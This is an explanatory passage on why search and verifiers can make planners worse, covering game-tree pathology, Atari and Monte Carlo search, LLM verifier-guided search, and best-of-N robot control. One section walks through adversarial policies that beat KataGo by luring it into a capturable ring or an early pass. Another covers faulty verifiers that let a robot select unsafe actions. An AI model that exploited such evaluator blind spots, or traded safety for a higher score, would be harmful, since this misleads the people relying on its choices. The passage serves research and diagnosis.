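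Deeper search can add errors of its own when the planner predicts the consequences of its actions with an imperfect model. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing an object. Its model assumes that the object won't roll or slide away, so the robot keeps over-correcting and eventually pushes the object off the surface. In their bound, the loss from model errors like this grows with H, while the loss from a bad leaf score shrinks. *Model Predictive Actor-Critic* (2021) has a simpler bound, in which the model's contribution is proportional to (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that factor is 4.1 at H = 5 and 8.8 at H = 20. Return may therefore rise with depth at first and fall later, even if the evaluator is no worse at the deeper leaves. Engineers can check for model error by carrying out the chosen actions and comparing the resulting positions with the predicted ones. Games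 provide the clearest evidence about evaluators because the rules or an emulator supply exact consequences.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Around 1980, Dana Nau and D. F. Beal independently found games in which deeper search consistently led to worse moves, an effect now called lookahead pathology. This was surprising because chess and checkers programs had steadily improved as faster computers let them search deeper.

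*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) analyses a game that Judea Pearl invented to study the efficiency of search methods. The board is a grid of randomly placed 1s and 0s. One player cuts it in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square is a 1. Nau set the probability of a 1 at 0.382, which keeps the game balanced however long it lasts. The evaluator counts the 1s left on the board, which is sensible because the more there are, the more likely the player who moves last is to have a forced win.

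Nau then calculated how often a planner finds the right move when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. With seven or fewer moves left, deeper search tended to help. In longer games, deeper search hurt increasingly often, unless it came within a move or so of the end. The evaluator is far more accurate late in the game than early on, so in these cases deeper search led to worse choices even though it used better estimates.

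The backup rule explains how this can happen. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, consider a player with two possible moves and an evaluator that mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, with probability e. If both moves win, the position looks lost only when the evaluator misjudges both, which has probability e². If only one move wins, the probability of error is e(1 − e). If both moves lose, a mistake about either makes the position look won, so the probability of error is 1 − (1 − e)². With e = 0.1, these probabilities are 1%, 9% and 19%. One move of lookahead therefore reduces the error below the evaluator's 10% when the player has a winning move, but nearly doubles it when the player has none.

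In Pearl's game, the bad case outweighs the good ones because a winning move leaves the opponent in a lost position, where errors grow. If we apply these formulas level by level to the game's balanced mix of positions, with a 10% error rate at every leaf, the planner misjudges the root 14% of the time after two levels of search, 19% after four and 25% after six.

So why does chess escape? Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, varied several features of artificial game trees and then tested real games. Pathology was most likely, and most severe, under three conditions:

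- There are many moves in each position. Taking the best of many scores gives a mistaken one more chances to win.
- Neighbouring positions have unrelated values. In chess, a position one move away from a good one is usually fairly good too, so one misjudged leaf has less influence. In Pearl's game, the final squares are independent of each other.
- The evaluator has few distinct scores. Luštrek explains that repeated maximizing and minimizing discards the high and low values, so that after a few levels only two may remain.

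Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the second condition matters. Luštrek built a model with unrelated neighbours that wasn't pathological. The model gave each position a value on a continuous scale and added normally distributed noise to the evaluator's estimates. Positions deep in the tree are often clearly won or clearly lost, so the noise rarely makes the evaluator mistake one for the other. According to Luštrek, the earlier models were pathological because of their assumption that the evaluator confuses wins with losses equally often at every depth.

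The real games also had pathological positions. According to Zuckerman and colleagues' review of the 2010 experiments, between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames were pathological, although deeper search helped overall. In the sliding-tile 8-puzzle, the figure was 19.7%. The African board game kalah, modified to give players enough moves, was pathological throughout. A curve averaged over all positions would have hidden the chess cases, so the engineers should draw a separate curve for any particular kind of problem on which a planner fails.

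Researchers should also plot the results of the planner's decisions rather than the accuracy of its scores. Zuckerman and colleagues describe an earlier study of king-and-rook against king endgames, in which searching deeper could make the scores less accurate but the moves better. The errors were similar across the leaves, so the scores shifted together and stayed in the same order.

*Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko et al., 2003) showed that deeper lookahead can hurt a planner that has no opponent, even when its evaluator never overestimates the distance to the goal and its estimates are consistent from one step to the next. Engineers therefore still need to run the test when an evaluator meets these standard requirements for a good heuristic.

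### Atari agents that scored less when they looked ahead

Pearl's game is artificial and its evaluator is a simple count, but Hallak and colleagues found the same kind of failure in neural networks that already played Atari games at a superhuman level. These Rainbow agents had trained on 50 million frames without search. An agent estimates the value of each action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. Hallak and colleagues added the tree search described earlier, with the emulator as its model, and measured the median score over 200 episodes at each search depth.

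The search often lowered the score, sometimes to the level of an agent that moves at random. The largest drop came at depth 1. A bad world model can't explain the result because the model was exact, and a reward error can't explain it because R itself fell.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. In one frame, the ball is dropping and the paddle should go left. Without search, the network gives "left" the highest value. With one step of search, the planner uses the network to evaluate the position after each action. The position after "left" gets the lowest value, so the planner moves the paddle right.

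Hallak and colleagues attribute the reversal to the network's training data. A well-trained agent nearly always goes left here, so the data contains many positions that follow that move. The network correctly gives the position after this move a low value, because the agent is about to lose. The data contains very few positions that follow the other moves, and the network's estimates for those drift towards a typical, higher value. The search then compares an accurate low value for going left with overestimates for the other moves.

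Two measurements support this account. The agent with one step of search chose the same action as the original agent in only 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite, where the search did the most harm. The second measurement was the Bellman error, which is the gap between the network's value for an action and the sum of that action's reward and the network's discounted value for the next state. This error was 1.5 times lower in Breakout for the actions the original agent preferred than for the rest, and 2 times lower in Frostbite.

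This is compatible with the bounds. ε is the greatest error in any position, so it can be very large even when the network is accurate in the positions the agent usually reaches. The bounds also don't cover how search compares with no search. At depth 0 the agent relies on estimates for a familiar position, while at depth 1 it relies on estimates for several unfamiliar ones, with only one exact reward to offset their errors. Deeper trees contain more exact rewards and discount the leaf estimates more heavily, which is consistent with depth 1 being the worst.

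The correction that Hallak and colleagues designed lowers the score of every branch that starts with an action the original agent wouldn't have taken. For A possible actions and depth d, the penalty is

γ^d · [√(ln A) · (δₑ√d − δₒ√(d−1)) − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8]

where δₒ is the Bellman error of the original agent's preferred action and δₑ is the average for the other actions. If δₒ = 1, δₑ = 2 and d = 2, the bracket comes to 1.8 with 4 actions and 2.8 with 18, the number in Frostbite. More actions mean more unfamiliar leaves, which makes the selection effect larger.

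With the penalty, scores rose steadily with depth in every game tested. At depth 4 they were more than double the original agents' scores, and in BeamRider about five times as high. Plain search did just as well only in Asteroids. The researchers multiplied the penalty by a constant they chose by trying several values, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

They also trained new agents from scratch with the search switched on. The plain search then needed no penalty, because the networks learned from the positions that searching agents reach. After two days of training on the same hardware, the Asteroids score was 2,093 for agents that searched one step and 17,929 for those that searched four. In Breakout the scores at depths 1 to 4 were 385, 581, 420 and 620, so the improvement wasn't steady. These agents used a different learning method from Rainbow, so the comparison isn't exact. Still,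 the results are good evidence that the earlier drop came from a mismatch between the evaluator and the search, and that neither was useless on its own.

### A falling curve with a perfect evaluator

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) prove in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that R can fall even when the model is exact and the evaluator is correct.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, grows its tree one position at a time. In each round it walks down from the root, choosing at every position the move with the highest value of

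Q + c·√(ln n(parent) / n(child))

Here Q is the move's average score so far, and n counts visits. The second term is large for moves the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours them. When the walk reaches a new position, the evaluator scores it, and the search includes that score in the average for every position along the path. This backup rule takes an average, whereas Shannon's program took a minimum or a maximum. With unlimited time the averages settle on the best move, because the search spends a growing share of its visits on good replies, but in the worst case this takes extraordinarily long.

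Nguyen and Ramanujan tested the method on artificial 50-move games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability they call the critical rate. At a rate of 0 no move is a mistake, and at a rate of 1 only one move is right. They sampled the evaluator's scores from those that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions before it searches. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran the search with budgets of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds. They then divided the share of correct first moves at each budget by the share at 10 rounds, so a ratio below 1 means that the extra search led to fewer correct first moves.

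The search was pathological at a critical rate of 1, whatever the other settings. At 0.9, the pathology was clearest with many moves per position and a high c, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax search also became pathological in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

The theorem covers games with a critical rate of 1 and an evaluator that is right about every position. The search is still pathological if the exploration constant c is at least √(N³/(2 ln N)) for a budget of N rounds. A constant that large makes the search explore evenly, level by level, regardless of the scores. In a game with two moves per position, the first level is 100% wins below the winning move and 0% below the losing move. One level further down the shares are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%, so the gap halves at each level. Since most positions in an evenly grown tree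 lie near the bottom, the two averages become almost the same, and small chance differences in which positions the search has visited can determine which average is higher. A planner that looked one move ahead and relied on its evaluator would have played correctly every time.

For N = 100, the theorem requires c to be about 330, far above the common values of around 1. But the experiments produced pathology at much lower values of c than the theorem requires. It is less clear whether this happens in real applications, which Nguyen and Ramanujan left to later work. They estimated critical rates in chess and found rates above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled, but a real game mixes forgiving and unforgiving positions. They recommend that anyone who uses the method plot performance against search budget before relying on it.

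If R falls, engineers should vary the backup rule before they retrain anything. They can keep the same tree and leaf scores, and compare the move chosen by averaging with the move chosen by taking minimums and maximums. If the second move is better, the leaf scores contained enough information and the averaging lost it. Zuckerman and colleagues similarly modified minimax while keeping the same evaluator. Their version also tracks the probable error of each score, and stops searching where another level would increase the error. It showed no pathology in games where ordinary minimax did.

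### An error that survived ten million positions

The failures described so far come from errors that search amplifies, but search can also leave an error almost unchanged. The clearest example is the attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023).

KataGo combines Monte Carlo tree search with a network that suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning. It trains to win games of Go, which is also what its designers want, and the rules determine who has won. R and U are therefore equal, so any failure must come from the planner.

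Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, but it wins against KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. The adversary's win rate against the standard version of KataGo depended on how many positions KataGo visited before each move.

| Positions KataGo visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
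|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but very slowly. KataGo was already much stronger than any human at 4,096 positions per move, and searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on expensive home computers. The last two rates are rough because each comes from only 50 games. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 69% to 91% and from 58% to 84%, so the apparent improvement between them could be chance. The largest search also required 1,024 parallel threads, and using more threads to search the same number of positions tends to weaken the program. Ten million positions might have helped somewhat more with fewer threads.

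KataGo's forecasts show that the fault is in its internal evaluator. For most of a typical losing game, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. A planner that correctly maximizes a bad reward gets about the return it predicted, but KataGo predicted wins and lost. Some shortfall is normal because selection inflates the score of any chosen plan, but losing 97% of games rated as almost certain wins is not. Plotting V, the value the planner predicts for its chosen move, makes this gap visible. R and U alone would appear as two low, nearly flat lines, which might suggest that KataGo was pursuing the wrong goal.

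An earlier adversary from the same project shows which errors search does remove. It tricked KataGo into passing too early. In Go the game ends when both players pass, so the adversary passed in turn and won on points. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games. After its last move in these games, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5%, when the true figure was 1.2%. But with eight positions per move the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and from 32 positions it could no longer exploit KataGo at all. (An adversary that took KataGo's search into account still won 88% of games at eight positions, but only 8% at sixteen.)

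Both adversaries exploited an evaluator that was confidently wrong, but they seem to differ in how many moves ahead the search had to look to find the correction. When a search tries passing and then lets the opponent pass, the game ends and the search gets the true score from the rules. The ring of stones may stay on the board for many moves before the capture, and the network misjudges nearly every position along the way. Averaging even a million of those estimates can't remove the mistake, because they share it.

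The usual curve for KataGo did not show this. In games between versions of the program, playing strength rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of visits doubles. The search-budget test covers only the situations that engineers put into it, and it took a trained adversary to find the ones where search hardly helps. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to use the ring from the adversary's games and beat KataGo at 100,000 positions per move without computer help. Retraining on ring positions helped against the original adversary, but not against one that trained further.

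### Reading the curves

A curve narrows the list of possible faults but usually leaves more than one. Using the table requires a sound measure of U and enough test cases to tell a real change from noise.

| As the search budget rises | What could explain it | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| R and U both rise | The planner was missing good plans, or was relying on poor leaf scores that deeper search replaces. A reward error may still appear at higher budgets. | Whether a better evaluator gives the same gain at a low budget |
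| R rises while U stays level or falls | If U falls, there is a reward error. If U stays level, the extra reward may simply be for things the designers don't care about. | The plans that gained the most reward |
| R and U both fall | The evaluator is unreliable in unfamiliar positions, the backup rule loses information, or errors in the world model build up. The reward may be wrong as well. | The same search with an exact model, then with a different backup rule |
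| R falls while U rises | There is a reward error and also a fault in the planner, which happens to push its choices towards what the designers want. | The reward, before anyone repairs the planner |
| R falls and then recovers | Poor leaf scores dominate shallow searches, and exact rewards outweigh them in deeper ones. | The evaluator's error in positions that training rarely visited |
| R and U stay low and V stays high | The evaluator makes the same mistake throughout the tree, or the world model predicts success that never comes. | How many moves pass before the evaluator's score changes sharply |
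| R and V stay high and U stays low | The planner is earning the reward as predicted, and the reward is wrong. | Whether any plan with a high U earns a comparable reward |
| Nothing changes | The planner already finds the best available plan, its new candidates are all alike, or the reward doesn't distinguish between the options. | A deliberately different plan, scored by hand |

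## Replacing the evaluator with an exact one

If engineers have the true outcomes for a set of test problems, from an answer key or a simulator, they can measure how much of the planner's performance loss comes from the evaluator. They replace the evaluator with one that knows the true outcomes, keep the candidates, the backup rule and the reward the same, and measure how much performance improves. That improvement is the evaluator's share of the loss, and the rest comes from candidate generation, the backup rule or the reward.

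For best-of-N, this substitution test doesn't need a new run. An exact evaluator picks a correct answer whenever the candidates include one, so its score is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. Cinquin and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The solution that their process reward model scored highest was correct 72.7% of the time, and at least one of the eight was correct 79.8% of the time. An exact evaluator would therefore remove 7.1 points of the 27.3% failure rate, or about a quarter of the failures. The other 20.2 points come from candidate generation.

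That quarter is an upper limit on what a better verifier could achieve. Suppose the language model guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options. Eight guesses include the right answer 90% of the time, so an exact evaluator scores 90%. No real verifier could match that, because it couldn't find the right guess by reading the solutions.

The test also cannot detect reward errors as long as the plans are graded with that same reward. If an answer key accepts invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right number, an exact evaluator accepts it too. To find how much of the error comes from the reward, someone has to apply the designers' own standard to the plans that the exact evaluator picks.

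### What returned in three tasks

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), Chen, White and colleagues ran the test on CodeLlama-13B, an early open model for writing code. The model wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In the simplest version, the model wrote five programs and a verifier chose one.

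| Task | One answer, no verifier | Best of five, best language-model verifier tested | Best of five, exact evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Bird | 16.0% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| GSM8K | 39.4% | 47.6% | 64.1% |

On GSM8K, the exact evaluator recovered 16.5 points, so a better verifier was well worth building. On Bird, it recovered 3.3 points and left 73% of the problems unsolved, because the model seldom wrote a correct query. On Spider, there were almost no points left to recover.

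Earlier in the same study, the evaluator's share on Spider was much larger. When the verifier was given only the queries, accuracy was 61.5% at best, which put the evaluator's share at 9.5 points. Chen and colleagues examined 50 pairs of Bird queries that one verifier had ranked wrongly, and in half of them the query it ranked higher didn't run. They then had the program run every query, reject those that failed and give the verifier the results of the rest. This closed nearly the whole gap on Spider without any change to the model that wrote the queries.

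Engineers can also do the reverse, keeping the evaluator and improving the candidates. In *Learn from What We HAVE*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for a simulated robot that lifts rods without knowing where their weight lies. Before each of the robot's five attempts, the verifier uses the results of earlier attempts to choose among 20 proposed actions. The robot failed on about 30% of rods, but on only 4.8% when the researchers added the right action to the candidates. Candidate generation was therefore the main problem with the rods. On objects of unfamiliar shapes and sizes, the same help lowered failures only from 28.1% to 24.5%. The verifier was probably the main problem there, since most failures remained even with the right action among the candidates.

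The shares of failures fixed by the two swaps needn't add up to 100%. If one candidate in 20 is good and the verifier picks another, either a better verifier or better candidates could fix the failure, so it counts toward both shares. If no candidate is good and the verifier would have rejected a good one, neither swap alone fixes the failure. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* therefore analyses the candidates' coverage, the verifier's errors and the sampling method together.

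### Rollouts as a stand-in for the exact evaluator

An answer key can grade a finished solution but not a partial one. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they used an exact evaluator with tree search, which builds a program line by line. On Bird, the search missed 25 problems that a simpler method solved by repeatedly revising a complete query. In 12 of the 25, it chose the wrong partial query from several with equal scores. Such ties can easily occur early in a search, when no completed query is correct yet, so every option scores zero.

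The usual method is rollouts. The language model completes the same partial solution many times, and a program checks each final answer against the key. The fraction of correct answers estimates the partial solution's value under the model's policy. If even one answer is correct, researchers usually count the partial solution as valid, meaning it can still lead to the right answer.

A few rollouts can easily fail to show that a beginning is valid. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all k rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^k.

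| Chance that one completion succeeds | All 4 rollouts fail | All 16 rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 66% | 19% |
| 5% | 81% | 44% |
| 1% | 96% | 85% |

Rollouts can also err in the other direction, when the model makes a mistake and still stumbles on the right answer.

Developers often train verifiers on rollouts too, so the noise gets into the evaluator. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) compared a verifier's scores for ten correct solutions to the same question. The scores varied considerably, especially on hard questions, and the paper attributes this partly to the small number of rollouts used in training. Averaging the scores of two verifiers raised the accuracy of one search method on GSM8K from 83.6% to 84.8%. This partial substitution test shows that noise in the scores caused at least 1.2 points of the loss.

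Even unlimited rollouts would not always guide a search correctly, because they measure how well the model does when it continues alone. Suppose the search will choose once more, among eight sampled next steps, and then let the model finish. After beginning A, every next step leads to success half the time. After beginning B, 30% of next steps always lead to success and the rest always lead to failure. Rollouts correctly estimate the model's success rate as 50% from A and 30% from B. But a search that can recognize the good steps would succeed 94% of the time from B and only 50% from A.

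*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that beam search can fall short even with an error-free value function. It also describes a seemingly useless evaluator that contains enough information for a different search. The evaluator's score for each partial text is the correct value of the text one step earlier. All the options for the next step therefore get the same score, and a program that only moves forward has no basis for choosing among them. But the score does reveal whether the previous step was a mistake, so a program that can delete steps could use it. An exact evaluator would greatly improve the forward-only program, but a different search method might too, so how much of the failure is attributed to the evaluator depends on the search that uses it.

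### Verifier-guided search that fell behind plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used rollouts to find out why a search that starts well can end up worse than no search at all. They studied step-level beam search, which works as follows:

1. The language model writes K possible first steps.
2. A verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best b.
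3. The model writes K/b continuations of each survivor, which makes K candidates again.
4. The search repeats the last two steps until the b survivors are complete solutions.

With b = 8 and K = 64, for example, each survivor gets eight continuations.

Yu and colleagues tried two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model learns from whether whole solutions reached the right answer, and it estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to one. A process reward model estimates only whether each step is correct. The two can disagree about a step that correctly restates the question, because it may bring the solution no closer. The outcome value model's estimate is closer to the expected return, which a search should usually maximize.

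The language models were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems came from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The researchers compared b finished solutions from the search with b independent attempts by the same language model. They measured each method's coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. The search had the advantage of more computation, since it generated eight continuations for every one it kept.

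With a single finished solution, the search did better than independent sampling. On GSM8K, the search with a process reward model led by more than 20 points, but it had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, the search with an outcome value model fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The next table gives the search's lead over independent sampling for DeepSeekMath, by MATH problem difficulty. For the last column, the researchers left Level 5 problems out of the training data.

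| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The search therefore fell furthest behind on hard problems, the ones it is supposed to help with. The process reward model did worse at 32 solutions, but this may not be typical of such models. Yu and colleagues noticed that its training data was noisy and lacked some labels.

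To find the cause, they examined the problems that the search with an outcome value model failed to solve, with b = 8 and K = 64. They labelled a partial solution valid if any of its rollouts (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. A failure counted as a generation failure if the model produced no valid candidates at some step, and as a selection failure if it produced valid candidates but the search kept none of them. Selection failures made up 77.1% to 88.6% of all failures, depending on the model and the problems.

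### How far to trust the 77–89%

These labels depend on very few rollouts, so on hard problems they can make a faultless verifier appear to make errors. Suppose every partial solution leads to a correct answer in 1% of completions. All are equally good, so the verifier can't choose badly. With 16 rollouts each, about 15% of them are labelled valid by chance. About 28% of the time, none of the eight candidates the verifier keeps is labelled valid, while at least one of the 56 it discards nearly always is, so the step counts as a selection failure. If the odds stay the same for ten steps, this happens at least once in 96% of searches.

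Using few rollouts can also hide a selection failure. If the search discards the only valid candidate and the rollouts also miss it, the failure counts as a generation failure. The exact percentages could therefore be too high or too low, and running more rollouts on a sample of the failures would have been a useful check.

Coverage also rises with the variety of the solutions, which causes a separate problem. Suppose a verifier picks a good beginning for 80% of problems, and all the finished solutions continue from that beginning and succeed or fail together. Coverage is then 80% whether the search returns one solution or 32. If an independent attempt succeeds 20% of the time, 32 attempts have a coverage of 99.9%. The search is therefore 60 points ahead of independent sampling with one solution and 20 points behind with 32, though the verifier hasn't changed. Real searches do lose variety.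 Wang, Song and colleagues found that near-duplicates such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" became more common as the search sampled more steps at once. When they merged the duplicates and kept the same verifier, the search used about a third as many tokens and accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.6%.

Coverage is also a useful measure only if someone can recognize the correct solution at the end. This is realistic for computer-checked proofs, as Yu and colleagues note. But a user who wants one answer to an ordinary mathematics question also needs a verifier to choose among the 32 attempts. When Cinquin and colleagues compared single answers, beam search scored about 72%, not significantly different from best-of-8 at 72.7%. Beam search used much more computation without improving accuracy, though it was not 20 points behind.

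A further experiment by Yu and colleagues strengthens the case against the verifiers and comes closest to a true substitution test. They took up to 256 candidates for the first step and compared the verifier's selection with an exact selection based on the rollout labels. As the number of candidates grew, the exact selector found a valid one for more problems, while the verifier's success rate improved only slightly, levelled off or fell. Because both selected from the same candidates, the growing gap was due to the selection, though the test covered only the first step.

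The other experiment kept the verifier but had it score finished solutions instead of partial ones. The language model completed each partial solution once, and the verifier scored the result. Selection accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.0 points, even without the answer key, so the verifier was evidently better at judging complete solutions. Cinquin and colleagues found the same with a different verifier, whose scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

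The verifiers probably caused most of the failures on the problems studied, but relying on the 77–89% figure would be unwise.

### How accurate a verifier has to be

Researchers can learn more by testing evaluators of intermediate accuracy as well as an exact one. Chen and colleagues simulated verifiers of different accuracies by inverting the exact score in a chosen share of cases, picked at random. When the model wrote complete programs and the verifier chose one, performance rose steadily with accuracy. Tree search did worse than the simpler methods up to an accuracy of 80%, then improved sharply at 90% and overtook them. The real verifiers mostly fell short of that accuracy. With them, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the simpler methods and brought negligible gains.

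The 90% threshold is specific to those tasks, as a formula from Li and colleagues helps to show. Suppose a fraction g of candidates is correct, and the verifier judges any candidate correctly with probability v, independently of everything else. If the planner picks at random among the candidates that the verifier accepts, then with enough candidates its choice is correct with probability

gv / [gv + (1 − g)(1 − v)]

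| Correct candidates | Verifier 60% accurate | Verifier 90% accurate | Verifier 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 14% | 50% | 92% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 8% | 50% |

Li and colleagues prove that under these assumptions any verifier with an accuracy above 50% does better than taking a single sample, and every entry in the table is consistent with this. But when only one candidate in a hundred is correct, even a 99% accurate verifier accepts as many wrong candidates as correct ones on average, so the answer it selects is wrong half the time. An exact evaluator would reach 100% in every row. The evaluator's share of the loss therefore tends to be largest on hard problems, as long as the candidates include some correct ones.

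Real verifiers don't make independent mistakes. A wrong solution that looks convincing may fool a verifier every time, so a single accuracy figure can be misleading. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner, 2026) proves that results depend on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers it accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts as the acceptance threshold changes. Results with few candidates therefore generally can't predict results with many, because with many candidates only the very highest scores matter, and a small sample rarely contains any. Even if a team's accuracy rises between one candidate and eight, the team still has to test a hundred to find out how accurate the system is with that many.

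*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes a way to tell whether failures in programming tasks come from generating candidates or selecting among them. It compares performance under a series of verifiers. The first accepts every program, and the next three are artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs. The last three use the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, and both sets together, which is also how the programs are graded. If performance hardly changes across the series, the problem is the candidates.

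In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026), every search method tested scored substantially lower when the language model's own judgement replaced a specialized verifier. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scoring scales, repeated evaluations and separate criteria improve a verifier, and that the better verifier directly improves best-of-N on long tasks such as writing code and controlling robots. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) concludes that tree search works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, and can do harm when scores correlate only weakly with correctness.

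Comparing different tasks gives weaker evidence than swapping evaluators within one task. In *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that tree search helped most in a number-guessing game with a reliable evaluator, and little in detective cases and lateral-thinking puzzles, where the evaluators were rules of thumb. But the games differ in many other ways, and the researchers also blame the language models' poor questions. Running the detective cases with an exact evaluator would have separated the effect of the evaluator from that of the questions.

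### Robots with a deliberately faulty simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed the substitution test in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* by starting with an exact simulator as the verifier and then adding errors to it. Cobbe and colleagues (2021), whom they cite, had already used a learned verifier to select solutions to mathematics problems and seen something like the rise and fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

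The robot's policy, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It was tested on 60 simulated tasks, such as placing an object while avoiding obstacles or a human hand. At each decision, the policy proposed N short sequences of actions. The verifier simulated the first five control steps of each sequence and scored them, weighting predicted safety and progress equally. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then planned again. Of the three faulty verifiers, one used object positions with errors that had a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction, and the other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly. The errors affected only the scoring, so the policy and the world in which the robot acted stayed the same.

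| Selection | Completed the task safely | Violated a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selecting from more candidates helped even with faulty verifiers. But the verifiers' errors eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completion and about four fifths of the possible reduction in violations.

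In some tasks the result reversed. With a verifier that misjudged positions, the robot successfully handed over a soda can in five of ten attempts with 5 candidates and in one of ten with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose such examples after seeing the results because they showed the effect, so they are little guide to how often it happens. When the robot had to place a frying pan, the verifier's score for the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between 5 and 75 candidates, while the exact score for the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Safe completion stayed near zero with the faulty verifier and reached 100% with the perfect one, so the evaluator caused the whole loss in that task.

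Over all 60 tasks, half of the attempts failed even with the perfect verifier. Some of these failures may be due to the evaluator rather than the policy's candidates. The perfect verifier predicts the next five steps exactly, but not the outcome of the whole attempt, so it can still give the highest score to an action that looks good now and causes trouble later. That also counts as an evaluator error under the definition used here. The swap corrected only the simulation, not the short horizon or the scoring rule, so it probably underestimates the share of failures caused by the evaluator.

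### Accepted and missed violations

Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a verifier can select an unsafe action. In an accepted unsafe choice, the verifier predicts the violation, but the action's progress outweighs the penalty. Suppose one action scores −0.2 for safety and 0.6 for progress, and another scores 0 and 0.3. With each score weighted by one half, the totals are 0.20 and 0.15, so the verifier selects the unsafe action. In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier predicts no violation, but the action causes one.

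An accepted choice is a specification error, because the score lets the robot trade safety for progress, and the robot would make the same choice with a perfect simulator. A missed choice is a prediction error. Both arise in the score that ranks actions at decision time, so both count as evaluator errors when the benchmark requires safe completion. But they need different fixes, and replacing only the simulator reveals only the prediction errors.

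To isolate the missed choices, the researchers used a stricter rule that discards every action with a predicted violation and picks the remaining one with the most predicted progress. They applied it to saved decisions from 40 of the tasks, using the verifier that misjudged positions. The rule picked an unsafe action in 95 decisions when given the first 5 candidates and in 161 when given all 75. More candidates gave the rule more chances to pick an unsafe action that the verifier had predicted to be safe. No rule that relies only on the verifier's predictions can remove these choices.

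The two counts aren't perfectly comparable. The count for 5 candidates excludes 268 decisions in which every action had a predicted violation, and there were no such decisions with 75 candidates. Some of the increase could come from these difficult decisions entering the count. However, missed choices also rose with the number of candidates for the other two verifiers, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. Those counts excluded no decisions, so the trend is probably real.

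### What the attempted repairs achieved

Khattar and colleagues tested two repairs with 75 candidates. Soft best-of-N picks at random among the candidates and favours those with high scores, so that one overrated action is less likely to decide the matter. The probability of choosing candidate i is proportional to

exp(β·Vᵢ/σ)

where Vᵢ is the verifier's score, σ is the typical spread of scores, and β sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. The table gives the best of the settings reported for each verifier.

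| Verifier's fault | Safe completion, highest score → soft choice | Violations, highest score → soft choice |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly (β = 16) | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly (β = 8) | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Misjudged positions (β = 2) | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

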